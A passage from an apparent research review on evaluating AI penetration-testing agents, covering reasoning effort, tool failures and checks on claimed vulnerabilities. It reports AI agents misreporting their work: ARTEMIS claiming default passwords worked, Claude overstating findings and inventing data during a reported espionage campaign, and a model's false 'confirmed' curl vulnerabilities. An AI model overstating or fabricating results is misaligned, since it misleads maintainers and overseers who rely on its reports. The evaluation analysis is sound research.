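Model judges make it practical to label hundreds of trajectories, but they need safeguards. Benkraouda and colleagues hid the flag and any sign of success from their judge and required it to quote evidence for every positive finding. They used it only for questions that a program couldn't settle, such as whether the agent had understood an algorithm. The judge agreed with a human expert on 53 of 60 such decisions and was stricter in six of the seven disagreements. An evaluator comparing effort settings should also hide the setting from the judge, along with token counts and anything else that would reveal it.

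### Inefficient exploration

*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) describes CTFJudge, which uses a model to compare each trajectory with an expert's written solution. It gives separate scores for understanding the vulnerability, reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), exploitation, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The researchers tested seven models on 50 CTF puzzles, and most scored poorly on efficiency because they relied on brute force or repeated the same searches.

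Failed runs scored about as well as successful ones on reconnaissance and understanding the vulnerability, but much worse on exploitation, efficiency and adaptability. This suggests agents often found the weakness and then couldn't exploit it or change their approach. However, the judge could see the results of the agent's commands, so it may have marked a search as inefficient partly because the search failed. Scoring against a single expert solution can also penalise an agent that uses a different valid approach.

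An inefficient agent can still succeed. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, although the judge gave Pro a higher average score. Shao and colleagues didn't vary reasoning effort, so their results show where agents waste work but not whether reasoning reduces the waste.

Benkraouda and colleagues measured repetition with a program instead of a judge. On the harder puzzles, failed runs repeated more commands and reanalysed the whole program more often, while successful runs more often moved from analysis to writing a solver. Part of this difference may result from failure rather than cause it, because failed runs lasted six to eight times as long and had more time for repetition.

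### Reading a changed failure mix

*SWE-Test* reports where attempts failed at each effort level. Each of its 60 tasks is to find an input that reaches a particular branch of a real program. The developers found the branches by fuzzing, so they know that at least one input reaches each of them. A scoring program gives 2 points for taking the branch, 1 point for reaching the function that contains it, and a fraction of a point for getting partway to that function.

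An attempt can fail in two ways. In a navigation failure, the input never gets the program to the right function. In a constraint-satisfaction failure, the program reaches the function, but the input doesn't meet the condition for the target branch. Suppose that branch handles images with an impossible width. Submitting a file that the program rejects because it isn't an image would be a navigation failure, while submitting a valid image of ordinary width would be a constraint-satisfaction failure.

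The researchers ran GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, with one attempt per task at each setting. With feedback, the agent could check an input's score and revise the input. Without feedback, it had only the source code.

| Feedback | Effort | Navigation failures | Constraint failures | Passes | Passes among attempts that reached the function |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes | Low | 13 | 32 | 15 | 15 of 47 (32%) |
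| Yes | Medium | 10 | 33 | 17 | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Yes | High | 14 | 23 | 23 | 23 of 46 (50%) |
| No | Low | 26 | 30 | 4 | 4 of 34 (12%) |
| No | Medium | 27 | 31 | 2 | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| No | High | 23 | 26 | 11 | 11 of 37 (30%) |

With feedback, going from low to high effort increased navigation failures by only one, but their share of all failures rose from 29% to 38% because constraint failures fell from 32 to 23. Shares of failures are therefore a poor way to compare settings with different success rates.

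The last column is more informative because it treats the task as two stages. At high effort, the agent reached the right function about as often as at low effort, but once there it satisfied the condition half the time instead of a third. More reasoning seems to have helped the agent work out exactly what the input must contain, but not how to reach the function.

The total number of failures can also stay about the same while the tasks that fail change. Navigation failures went from 13 to 14, but high effort might have fixed five of the original failures and caused six new ones. A table of each task's result at both settings would show whether this happened.

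The gain in passes is also uncertain. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.17 for the rise from 15 to 23 with feedback, and about 0.10 for the rise from 4 to 11 without it. With feedback, McNemar's test could give a p-value from 0.008 to about 0.26, depending on how many tasks passed at both settings. Without feedback, the drop from four passes to two at medium effort could easily be due to chance.

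*SWE-Test* gives another reason for caution. In a separate run at its default effort, GLM-5.1 passed 14 tasks with feedback and one without. *SWE-Test* doesn't state which effort level is the default. If it is high, two runs at the same setting differed by nine passes with feedback, more than the difference between low and high effort.

Even a reliable change in these counts wouldn't show which planning failure was behind it. An agent might miss the condition because it misunderstood the code, kept adjusting the wrong part of the input, or stopped too soon. The researchers found some clues by reading trajectories. In successful runs with feedback, the agent used the intermediate scores to revise its hypotheses, while in some runs without feedback, it stopped after a near miss it couldn't detect.

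### Fewer commands in RedTeamLLM

Challita and Parrend (2025), in *RedTeamLLM*, counted how many commands an agent ran with and without a reasoning step. The agent used GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, so the experiment tests the effect of prompting a model to reason. One GPT-4o session analysed each result and planned the next step, and another ran the commands. They ran the agent five times with the reasoning session and five times without it on each of five easy practice machines.

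With reasoning, the agent used 37% to 68% fewer commands on four of the five machines. On the fifth, CTF4, it used 291% more and got only slightly further. Judged by the best of five runs, the agent completed more steps with reasoning on four machines, including CTF4, and the same number on the remaining one.

Challita and Parrend conclude that the agent chose better strategies because it analysed more before acting. They write that without the reasoning session, it got stuck on the same thoughts more often and regularly stopped to ask for permission. Both are planning failures from the list above, but they don't count how often each occurred.

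Commands fell on four of the five machines, which could easily be due to chance (two-sided p = 0.38). The drop in commands also overstates the savings, because the reasoning session made about as many calls to the model as the session that ran commands. Total calls therefore fell only where commands fell by more than half. If commands fell by 37%, total calls would rise by about 26%.

The number of commands is also ambiguous on its own, because an agent may use few commands by choosing them well or by stopping early. On CTF4, the agent with reasoning may have wasted commands, or it may have continued where the other agent stopped. Labeling the agents' behavior in those ten runs would help distinguish these explanations.

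### How an agent gets out of a dead end

An agent recovers from a wrong hypothesis in three steps. It notices that the evidence contradicts the hypothesis. It goes back to the point before it adopted the hypothesis, keeping the facts it has found but dropping the conclusions that depended on the mistake. Then it chooses a different test, ideally one that would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

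The contradiction is hard to notice because a failed command may mean that the idea behind it is wrong or only that the command itself is wrong. *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that misread such failures and abandon workable routes. The paper's system has a separate reviewer that diagnoses each failure. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a cap of 20 million tokens per target, the system completed 47.7% of subtasks on ten practice machines, compared with 34.2% for Claude Code. The system also keeps a permanent record of tasks and clues, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

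Deng and colleagues give an example from a machine called Falafel. PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords and failed 47 times to crack them without trying another way in. The researchers' newer system, PentestGPT v2, started the same way, but repeated failures raised its estimate of the route's difficulty, so it looked for other ways to log in. It found a flaw in how the site compared passwords.

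Across 13 machines, PentestGPT v2 backtracked at a rate of 34%, compared with 8% for PentestGPT. It changed direction after an average of 5.1 steps instead of 12.4, and did so successfully 2.6 times per machine instead of 0.4. These gains came from a new scaffold with better tools and memory as well as the difficulty estimate, so they don't show what reasoning training contributes.

A rule for abandoning difficult routes can also backfire, because the number of failed attempts doesn't show whether a route is wrong or correct but difficult. On a machine called PlayerTwo, the only way in was through an undocumented protocol. PentestGPT v2 identified the right service but dropped that route after three failed attempts.

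High reasoning effort doesn't guarantee good planning either. Lovelace and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 three times at extra-high effort on a longer target, using the current version of PentestGPT. Each run worked through 56 to 59 small tasks, almost all of them mapping or testing, and none gained access. The final records of two runs contain no attempt at exploitation. The agent kept subdividing the same parts of the target without committing to an attack. It never repeated an identical mapping task, so it wasn't forgetting its findings. None of the five labels describes this failure well, so coders need an "other" category. The scaffold showed the planner only part of the history at each step, which may have contributed.

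### Better first guesses or better recovery?

An agent can succeed because its first hypothesis is right or because it recovers from a wrong one. If f is the chance that the first hypothesis leads to success, and r is the chance of recovering when it doesn't, then

success rate = f + (1 − f) × r

Suppose an agent starts with f = 30% and r = 10%, for a success rate of 37%. Raising f to 50% gives 55%, while raising r to 40% gives 58%. A tester who sees only success rates can't tell these improvements apart, although the agent with r = 40% would cope much better with a misleading target.

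*SWE-Test* allows a rough separation of better first submissions from better recovery after failure, because an agent without feedback can't learn from the score of a failed input. Feedback added 11 passes at low effort, 15 at medium and 12 at high, whereas it should help more at high effort if reasoning mainly improves recovery. Going from low to high effort added about as many passes without feedback (seven) as with it (eight). This suggests that reasoning improved first submissions, although the agent may have considered and rejected several ideas in its thinking before it submitted anything.

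The paired traces from CyberBinGym, in which only the agent with maximum reasoning found the flawed code, are also consistent with better aim. Deng and colleagues tested five systems with three models each, with thinking off and on. Thinking raised the score on short web puzzles for all 15 pairs of system and model, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Most of those puzzles take only one to three steps, which leaves little room for recovery. On a network of five machines, where recovery should matter more, seven pairs gained one machine with thinking on and the other eight gained none. The researchers didn't compare backtracking with thinking off and on, so the cause of these gains is unknown.

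The best sign that reasoning models recover better is that the two Astra models formed and tested hypotheses on Zero Energy, but there was no version without reasoning to compare them with. More thinking can also lead to repetitive reasoning. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of general computer use, high effort improved five of ten models but cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate from 13.5% to 3.0%. The model got stuck repeating its reasoning and usually ran out of steps.

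The evidence that reasoning improves an agent's first guesses is stronger than the evidence that it helps the agent recover from wrong ones, but none of these experiments measured recovery on its own. A tester could measure it by saving a run just after the agent has adopted a wrong hypothesis and seen evidence against it, then continuing from that point several times at low and high reasoning effort. The results would show how often the agent abandons the hypothesis at each effort level, how many commands it takes to do so, and whether its next test is better.

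### Can coders trust the written reasoning?

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its action. An agent might write that it has ruled out an idea and then test it again, or give a plausible reason for a command it would have run anyway. In such cases, a coder who relies on the text labels the plan the agent described, which may differ from the one it followed.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, provide some evidence that a model's earlier reasoning text affects its next action. They took Kimi K3's trajectories from two tests outside security and had the model generate its next action 16 times with and without all the earlier reasoning. Removing the reasoning detectably changed the mix of actions in 25% of turns on software repair and 38% on general tool use, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

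Removing reasoning that looks useless can still make a model fail. Zeng and colleagues had a model mark reasoning that seemed safe to remove. Deleting the marked text after the first turn on the tool-use tasks lowered the success rate from 75% to 66%. Nine tasks changed from success to failure, and none changed from failure to success. Deleting it at later points made almost no difference.

These results show that earlier reasoning can influence later actions, but not that it gives the true reason for them. Deleting the reasoning also removes facts and plans the agent may need. Deleting all of it had no detectable effect in most turns, perhaps because the tool output contained enough information.

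The objection matters most for the two labels that depend on the agent's hypothesis. Coders can mostly identify forgetting, repetition and early stopping from commands and their results. They can infer hypotheses from what each command would test, using the written reasoning as supporting evidence. Relying mainly on commands also makes models easier to compare, because Kimi K3 shows its full reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro shows a summary and Claude models don't show theirs. Where the reasoning is available, coders can label a sample with and without it. If the labels change a lot, the conclusions about hypotheses depend on assuming that the model's explanation is accurate.

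## Finding out which tool and environment failures remain

An agent can choose the right next step and still fail because a command hangs, a program is missing or the model's provider returns an error. These failures can look like poor planning in a trajectory. For example, an agent that runs the same command three times may be ignoring the evidence, or it may be retrying a tool that works only some of the time. A tester who labels every such run a planning failure will overestimate how much better planning would help.

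### Seven failures between the model and the machine

| Failure | How it appears in a trajectory | Could more thinking help? |
|---|---|---|
| Command hangs or times out | No output, then a timeout message | Yes, if a smaller or faster command would do |
| Program expects live interaction | A prompt for input, then silence | Often, if the agent can supply the input in advance |
| Lost session state | A login, file or setting from an earlier step has gone | Yes, if the agent notices and can restore it |
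| Missing software | An error saying that a program or library doesn't exist | Yes, if the agent can install it or write a substitute |
| Graphical interface | The agent reads a page's code but never uses its controls, or clicks in the wrong place | A little, mainly by finding a text-based route |
| Misread output | The next step contradicts a result already on the screen | Yes, because the agent has the evidence it needs |
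| Failed call to the provider | An error or nothing at all where the model's reply should be | No, because the model isn't running |

More thinking can help only if the agent sees some sign of the fault and has another way to act.

Timeouts are a good example. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server, with a limit of 300 seconds per command. Agents often hit the limit when they tried to copy a whole database. An agent that considered the timeout might have requested less data. Waiting for the model took 4.5% to 31% of a typical run, depending on the model, and running tools took most of the rest. A time limit on the whole attempt would therefore have restricted tool use much more than thinking.

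Programs that expect live interaction were a bigger obstacle for early agents than for later ones. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) credits EnIGMA's interactive tools with improving success on puzzles that need a real terminal. A model that writes code well can sometimes avoid the problem by writing a script that sends the input.

Lost state can distort the record as well as the run. During one of the long Claude Opus 5 runs by Lovelace and colleagues, the target machine crashed. The researchers resumed on a fresh copy, and the rollback erased an exploitation task the agent had already selected, so the final record doesn't show that the agent chose it. State can also persist when it shouldn't. In Erdem's experiment, one tool kept its results between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs started with some of the work already done. Erdem estimates that this shortened each run by only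 5 to 30 seconds, but on another target it could have revealed an answer.

Misread output is the failure that thinking seems most likely to fix. In one stalled run of the older PentestGPT, the agent found the path of a web page inside a program, mistook it for a memory address, and spent the rest of the run tracing it in a debugger.

### Counting these failures separately

Provider faults can change a score a lot. In Erdem's Claude Sonnet 4 runs, 91 of 1,135 calls to Anthropic failed because its servers were overloaded. The scaffold didn't retry them, and 39 of the 100 runs ended early. An earlier draft of the paper counted these errors as refusals by the model.

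Claude exploited all three of the server's weak services in each of the 61 runs that weren't truncated, which puts its success rate without truncation at 95% or higher with 95% confidence. Counting the 39 truncated runs as failures makes Claude look much less reliable than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which succeeded in 85 runs. Leaving them out is reasonable here because most stopped after about three turns, before the agent had exploited anything.

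Excluding runs can also inflate an agent's score. Lovelace and colleagues count a run as a measure of reasoning only if the target worked and the agent's own behaviour ended the run. They reasonably exclude runs affected by broken networks, services that never started, scaffold crashes and provider limits. But they also exclude runs that reached a turn limit while the agent was still making progress. That rule removes some failures of slow agents, even though speed is part of what a budgeted test measures. Testers should write the exclusion rules before seeing any results and publish the score both with and without the excluded runs.

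Published failure categories often mix tool and environment faults with the model's mistakes. *MazeRunner* (Li et al.) has one category for attack code that doesn't work, whether the cause is a syntax error or an incompatible environment. The model is responsible for the syntax error but may not be for the incompatibility. A survey by He and colleagues attributes 19.7% of the VulnBot system's failures to tool errors, a label that could also cover both kinds of failure.

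Two studies of agents in general distinguish types of failure more clearly. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) separates cases where the agent chooses an action that contradicts its own reasoning from cases where it chooses a suitable action that then hits an error. *UniACE* (2026) identifies timeouts and overfull context windows mainly from signals that the software records, and uses a model to classify the rest. Where these signals exist, they are better evidence than a model's classification because nobody has to interpret them.

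Deng and colleagues give the most detailed count for penetration testing. They attribute 26% of their 200 failed attempts to a missing tool or incorrect syntax, and 16% to misread output or missing knowledge. They call this combined 42% "capability gaps" and expect better tools and documentation to fix them. Because the group includes missing knowledge as well as missing tools, 42% overestimates the share of environment failures alone.

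Their own experiments also suggest that fewer failures are fixable than the labels imply. On XBOW, a set of 104 short web puzzles, they classified 68% of failures as capability gaps. Adding the missing documentation to PentestGPT raised its success rate from 27% to 38%, which removed only about 15% of its failures. In a later test with GPT-5.2, a full set of tool interfaces raised the success rate from 54% to 68%, which removed about 30%. The systems and models differ, so these results don't refute the estimated share of capability gaps, but they show that a label is only a prediction about what a repair would achieve.

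### ARTEMIS on a live network

Most tests take place on machines that the testers built. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) instead used a university's working network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. Ten professionals each spent up to ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. The researchers gave the same task to several agents, including their own, ARTEMIS. Its supervisor writes instructions for sub-agents, up to eight of which worked at once, and a separate module checks findings before submission.

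The score rewarded both technical difficulty and severity. A version of ARTEMIS that used a mixture of models cost $59 an hour and came second overall, behind one professional, with nine valid findings out of 11 submitted. A version that used only GPT-5 cost $18 an hour and came seventh, with about six valid findings out of 11. The $18 figure and the second-place result belong to different versions, although the paper's abstract puts them close together. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings, so both versions were less accurate than most of their human competitors. Each version ran once on one network, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat.

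ARTEMIS's best-known weakness is its handling of graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found they could take control of Windows machines through TinyPilot, a tool that shows a remote computer's screen in a browser. ARTEMIS searched for known flaws in TinyPilot, reported some minor configuration errors and moved on.

Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about this and three other vulnerabilities it had missed, with one trial of up to two hours at each of five levels of detail. According to their results table, the agent found the TinyPilot flaw with a medium hint and when it knew only which machine to examine, but not with the most detailed hint. According to the paper's text, it succeeded with the medium and detailed hints. If the table is right, the graphical interface made the flaw harder, but not impossible, to find. The agent's habit of submitting a minor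 finding and leaving, a planning failure, may have mattered as much. With one trial per level, luck could also explain why it succeeded with less help and failed with the most detailed hint.

ARTEMIS also misread text. It reported that default passwords had worked because the server returned "200 OK", which means only that a page loaded. The page was the login form again. Anyone looking at a browser would have seen this immediately, but an agent could also have discovered it by trying a password that was certainly wrong and comparing the replies. More thinking might have led ARTEMIS to try this test.

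Working without a browser gave ARTEMIS one clear advantage. Six professionals found a flaw in a server with a modern web interface. An older server had the same flaw, but its encryption was too outdated for modern browsers to open the page, so the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and exploited the flaw.

### Why thinking helps less with images

An agent that works from screenshots has to see the screen correctly before it can reason about it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved visual perception far less than it improved performance on text and symbolic tasks.

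A likely reason is that thinking can't restore a detail that the model failed to see. If the model misreads the label on a button, a longer chain of thought starts from the same mistake. The benchmark's questions were single-turn and allowed no tools, so the results show a limit on thinking alone. An agent may do better because it can enlarge part of the screen or click and see what changes.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in 8,573 failed first attempts at visual puzzles by 24 models. Perception errors caused 53% of the failures, and abstract reasoning errors caused only 5%. Another 41% came from wrong inferences about things the image didn't show directly, and longer thinking might reduce these. When at least five models failed the same puzzle, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Switching models may therefore help less than changing the model's input.

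Neither benchmark used security tools or computer screens, so the percentages don't carry over to hacking agents. A tester needs to know whether the agent had a text-based way to do the same job. Failing to look for an available one may be a planning mistake, but if there wasn't one, a low score mostly reflects the model's vision and the quality of the interface.

### Does reasoning leave these failures untouched?

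Some developers and researchers argue that better reasoning fixes planning failures, while tool failures need engineering. Comparisons by Deng and colleagues partly support this. Better tool interfaces raised GPT-5.2's XBOW score by 14 points even though thinking was already on, so thinking had left many fixable failures. The same interfaces did not improve results on a five-machine network, where attacks need longer chains of steps.

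Their results also suggest, less directly, that thinking and better tools mostly fix different failures. Switching thinking on added an average of 7.5 points on XBOW across four older systems and 7.3 points for PentestGPT v2, which has much better tool interfaces. If thinking mostly worked around bad tools, it should have helped PentestGPT v2 less. The evidence is fairly weak, because PentestGPT v2 also has a new planner and memory, and its gains varied widely between models.

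Reasoning does seem to affect some tool and environment failures. In the data-analysis tests by Yuan and colleagues, thinking seems to have helped Gemma stop repeating file edits that kept failing. Timeouts also contributed to the gap between no reasoning and maximum reasoning on CyberBinGym. Perhaps the reasoning agent chose commands that finished sooner, or the faults happened by chance to hit the run without reasoning.

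The two Astra models went further and repaired their own tools on Zero Energy. Training with tools is as plausible a cause as their reasoning. A model that has practised on thousands of live tasks has encountered many broken programs, and some developers, including Kong and colleagues, penalise failed commands during training. Replacing a missing tool also doesn't seem to require long reasoning, since the agent that wrote its own Python substitutes in the tests by Peng and colleagues probably ran on a model that wasn't reasoning at length.

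A better interface can produce the same improvement. Lovelace and colleagues found that the newer PentestGPT with Claude Opus 4.8 completed all 14 subtasks on two machines where the older version with Kimi K2.5 had stalled at seven to nine. In the older version, a person typed the commands and described anything graphical on the screen. The model, the interface and the level of autonomy all changed, so we can't tell which one caused the improvement.

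Any comparison of how well agents recover from faults also needs a strict definition of recovery. Erdem counts an agent as having adapted if it issues a new command after a timeout, even if the new command fails too, which measures persistence rather than recovery. A better measure is whether the agent eventually gets the result the original command was meant to produce.

### Fixing the fault and rerunning

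The best way to tell an environment failure from a lack of skill is to repair the fault and see whether the agent then succeeds:

1. Find the step where the fault first appears, and restore the machine and the agent's history to the point just before it.
2. Continue from there several times with nothing changed.
3. Repair only the fault, and continue the same number of times with the same remaining budget.
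4. Compare the success rates, then read the runs that still fail for signs of another fault.

The unchanged runs are essential because any rerun gives the agent a second chance. Starting before the fault also matters because an agent that has already seen a tool fail may never use it again, and the repair would then appear to make no difference.

Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks after opening a program that waits for typed input, which the scaffold can't send. The tester adds a way to type into a running program and continues each task once under each of four conditions:

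| Reasoning effort | Fault left in place | Fault repaired |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 3 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| High | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

At low effort, three tasks succeed without the repair, so their earlier failures were partly bad luck. The repair adds eight successes. If nine tasks succeed only with the repair and one only without it, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is good evidence that the fault mattered. Nine tasks still fail after the repair, because the agent lacks the skill, is unlucky again or runs into another fault.

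High effort adds six successes with the fault in place but only two once it is repaired. The difference of four suggests that thinking helped the agent get around the fault, perhaps by writing a script that supplied the input. This difference is much less certain than the effect of the repair. Its standard error is also about four tasks if the conditions are treated as independent, so the tester would need roughly four times as many runs to be reasonably confident that it isn't zero.

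A repair must not give the agent new information about the target. For example, when depthfirst changed the prompt, it also told agents that a correct input would cause a crash, so the higher score can't be attributed to the clearer interface alone.

Lovelace and colleagues found a fault in the newer PentestGPT that would suit this test well. The component that carries out tasks could look up old notes, and in one run it used so many turns on lookups that it stopped one step short of full control of the machine. They removed its access to the notes. Continuing that run from just before the lookups, with and without access to the notes, would show whether the agent could have taken the last step.

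The method is harder to use on a live network like the one ARTEMIS attacked, because nobody can restore 8,000 working machines to an earlier state. Lin and colleagues plan to build copies of such environments that other researchers can run. Even with a copy, a tester should repair only the agent's own equipment. The old server that browsers refused to open was an obstacle on the target itself, and replacing its encryption would have made the task easier for the professionals but taught the tester nothing about their tools.

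## Checking claimed vulnerabilities and exploits

An agent can also report success when it has failed, as ARTEMIS did with the default passwords. A fabricated finding is a reported vulnerability or exploit that doesn't exist or doesn't work. An unchecked one raises the agent's score, and a maintainer may spend hours looking for a flaw that doesn't exist.

### How a detailed report can be false

A vulnerability report consists of a chain of claims about a program. These might be that an outsider controls a certain value, that the program never checks it, and that a large value therefore overwrites memory. A model that only reads the code may get nearly all of them right but miss a check in another file. If a report depends on ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. A wrong claim comes with function names and line numbers,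 just as the correct ones do.

Good writing can make an error in a vulnerability report harder to notice. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan noted that reports from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 read like condensed bug reports by a person, while those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 read more like a work log. A well-organised report used to suggest that someone had spent time on the problem, but a model can now write one in minutes whether or not the flaw exists.

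False findings fall into four groups, which need different checks:

| What is wrong | Invented example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw doesn't exist | The report says a program never checks a length, but it does so in another file | Running an input that should trigger the flaw |
| The flaw is real, but nobody can exploit it as claimed | The program crashes only with settings nobody uses, and the report claims full control of the machine | Trying the exploit on a normal installation |
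| The exploit never ran, or it failed | The agent writes that it logged in as administrator, but the login failed | Repeating the login on a fresh copy |
| The flag came from a shortcut or from memory | The agent finds the flag in a file the testers left behind | Reading the trajectory |

False claims also occur in real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. For example, it claimed to have obtained login credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic wrote that the attackers had to check Claude's results, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It didn't report what share of Claude's claims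 were false.

### Heelan's 100 runs

Heelan's trials do give a rate. He had found a use-after-free flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. In this kind of flaw, a program keeps using memory it has already released. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it to look for use-after-free flaws, and repeated the request 100 times. The model had no tools, so it could read the code but not run it.

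o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no flaw in 66, and Heelan counts another 28 reports as false. These add up to 102, which he doesn't explain. Perhaps a few runs produced more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 in none. The prompt urged the model to report nothing rather than something false, but Heelan hadn't tested whether this helped.

Precision is the share of reports that are true:

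precision = true reports / (true reports + false reports) = 8 / (8 + 28) ≈ 22%

All eight true reports describe the same flaw, so a reviewer who reads all 36 reports learns about one vulnerability.

Even 22% overstates the precision to expect in ordinary use, because Heelan knew that the code contained a flaw. Suppose that only one in ten pieces of code does, and that o3 makes false reports at the same rate whether or not the code is flawed. In 1,000 runs, it would produce 8 true reports from the 100 runs on flawed code and 280 false reports across all the runs, for a precision of 2.8%.

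Heelan's second test came close to that. He gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. But among the other reports, he found one that correctly described a similar, previously unknown flaw. He estimated the ratio of useful to useless output at about 1 to 50.

A ratio like that also makes true reports easier to miss. Heelan's proposed fix for the flaw he had found by hand was incomplete. Some of o3's earlier reports had already included the reason such a fix wouldn't work, but he doubts he would have read each one carefully enough to notice.

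### What an automatic check saves the reviewer

Suppose a program tests the evidence in each report before anyone reads it. It passes 90% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones, and a person needs an hour to review each report that passes.

| Reports to review | True | False | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heelan's first test, unchecked | 8 | 28 | 22% | 36 |
| The same, after the check | 7.2 | 1.4 | 84% | 8.6 |
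| One flawed piece of code in ten, unchecked | 8 | 280 | 2.8% | 288 |
| The same, after the check | 7.2 | 14 | 34% | 21.2 |

The check saves the most time where flaws are rare. It wrongly rejects one true report in ten, which is worth accepting for a maintainer with too much to read but not for a tester trying to measure everything a model can find. That tester should have a person review a sample of the rejected reports. In a comment under his post, Heelan similarly says that 99% nonsense is acceptable if something can filter it out.

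Human review is the bottleneck even for a large AI company. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from six months of scanning, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

### From invented to overstated reports at curl

The best long-run field evidence comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), by lead developer Daniel Stenberg, the share of incoming security reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. The team therefore went from reading about seven reports for each real vulnerability to more than 20. Stenberg blamed reports fabricated by AI and reports from people whom AI had misled in less obvious ways.

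LWN reports that Stenberg first tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He then shamed them in public, which helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. The payments had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, but Stenberg suspected that they also encouraged people to submit anything.

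Code contributions caused curl much less trouble than security reports did, because about 200 automated jobs test each contribution before a person has to look at it, and security reports had no comparable filter.

The reports then improved quickly. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the confirmed share was back to 15% or 16% and almost every report involved AI. In October, he wrote in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

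Ending the payments may have driven away the worst reporters, so better models may not explain the whole trend. But developers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend in an informal poll by Stenberg. Those projects hadn't all changed their rules when curl did, so better tools are probably part of the explanation.

A larger share of the reports sent to curl were real vulnerabilities, but this didn't reduce the work because the number of reports also doubled. In 2025, fewer than five of every 100 reports were real. At twice the volume, with 15% confirmed, there would be 30 real vulnerabilities and 170 other reports. Since late October 2026, curl has handled all but the most serious reports in public, partly so that outsiders can help assess them.

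AI-generated vulnerability reports can still contain exaggerated claims. In May 2026, a report by Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that only one was real. He notes that only the AI itself had confirmed them.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the curl team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

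Of the reports, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The second figure is somewhat lower because curl had recently raised its standard for calling a minor bug a vulnerability. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year.

This helps explain a much higher figure from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. The dashboard covers 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before any sorting. By November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 valid, or 94.2%. If the firms accepted any real bug as valid, this rate is consistent with the 91% at curl. Neither figure measures how many of the findings matter for security. The rate may be lower among unreviewed candidates,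 especially if Anthropic sent the most promising ones first.

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, is sceptical of the 94.2% rate in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It notes that the rate rose from 90.8% in May even though Anthropic had withdrawn 419 findings and marked more than 1,600 as duplicates. The duplicates are a weak objection, because a flaw that someone else also found is still real. The withdrawals could matter more. If the firms had judged all 419 valid but all were false, the rate would fall to about 88%. That would still be far better than o3's 22%, though Heelan counted unfiltered reports from a model that couldn't run anything.

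### Four checks, from strongest to weakest

A secret flag is the strongest check, because an agent can't guess it. Many older CTF puzzles have fixed flags that appear in published solutions, so a model may have memorised them. ExploitGym prevents this by generating its flags dynamically. A flag only works as a check where a tester can place a secret on the target.

The next best evidence is an input that passes CyberGym's two-version check, meaning it crashes the program before a fix but not after. This is weaker evidence than a flag because it shows only that the flaw exists. The check also requires a fix, so it can't confirm a newly discovered flaw, and Xiaomi's developers found that a faulty fix can make the result wrong.

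A clean rerun can also check claims of new flaws. The tester restores a fresh copy of the target, runs the submitted input or script without the agent, and looks for the claimed effect. This exposes invented output and exploits that worked only because of files or settings the agent had left behind.

Some real exploits depend on timing and fail on most runs. If an exploit works on a fifth of its runs, a checker who reruns it once has an 80% chance of wrongly rejecting it. With ten reruns, the chance falls to 11%. The new kernel flaw that o3 found depends on the timing of two connections, so checking an exploit for it might well take repeated runs.

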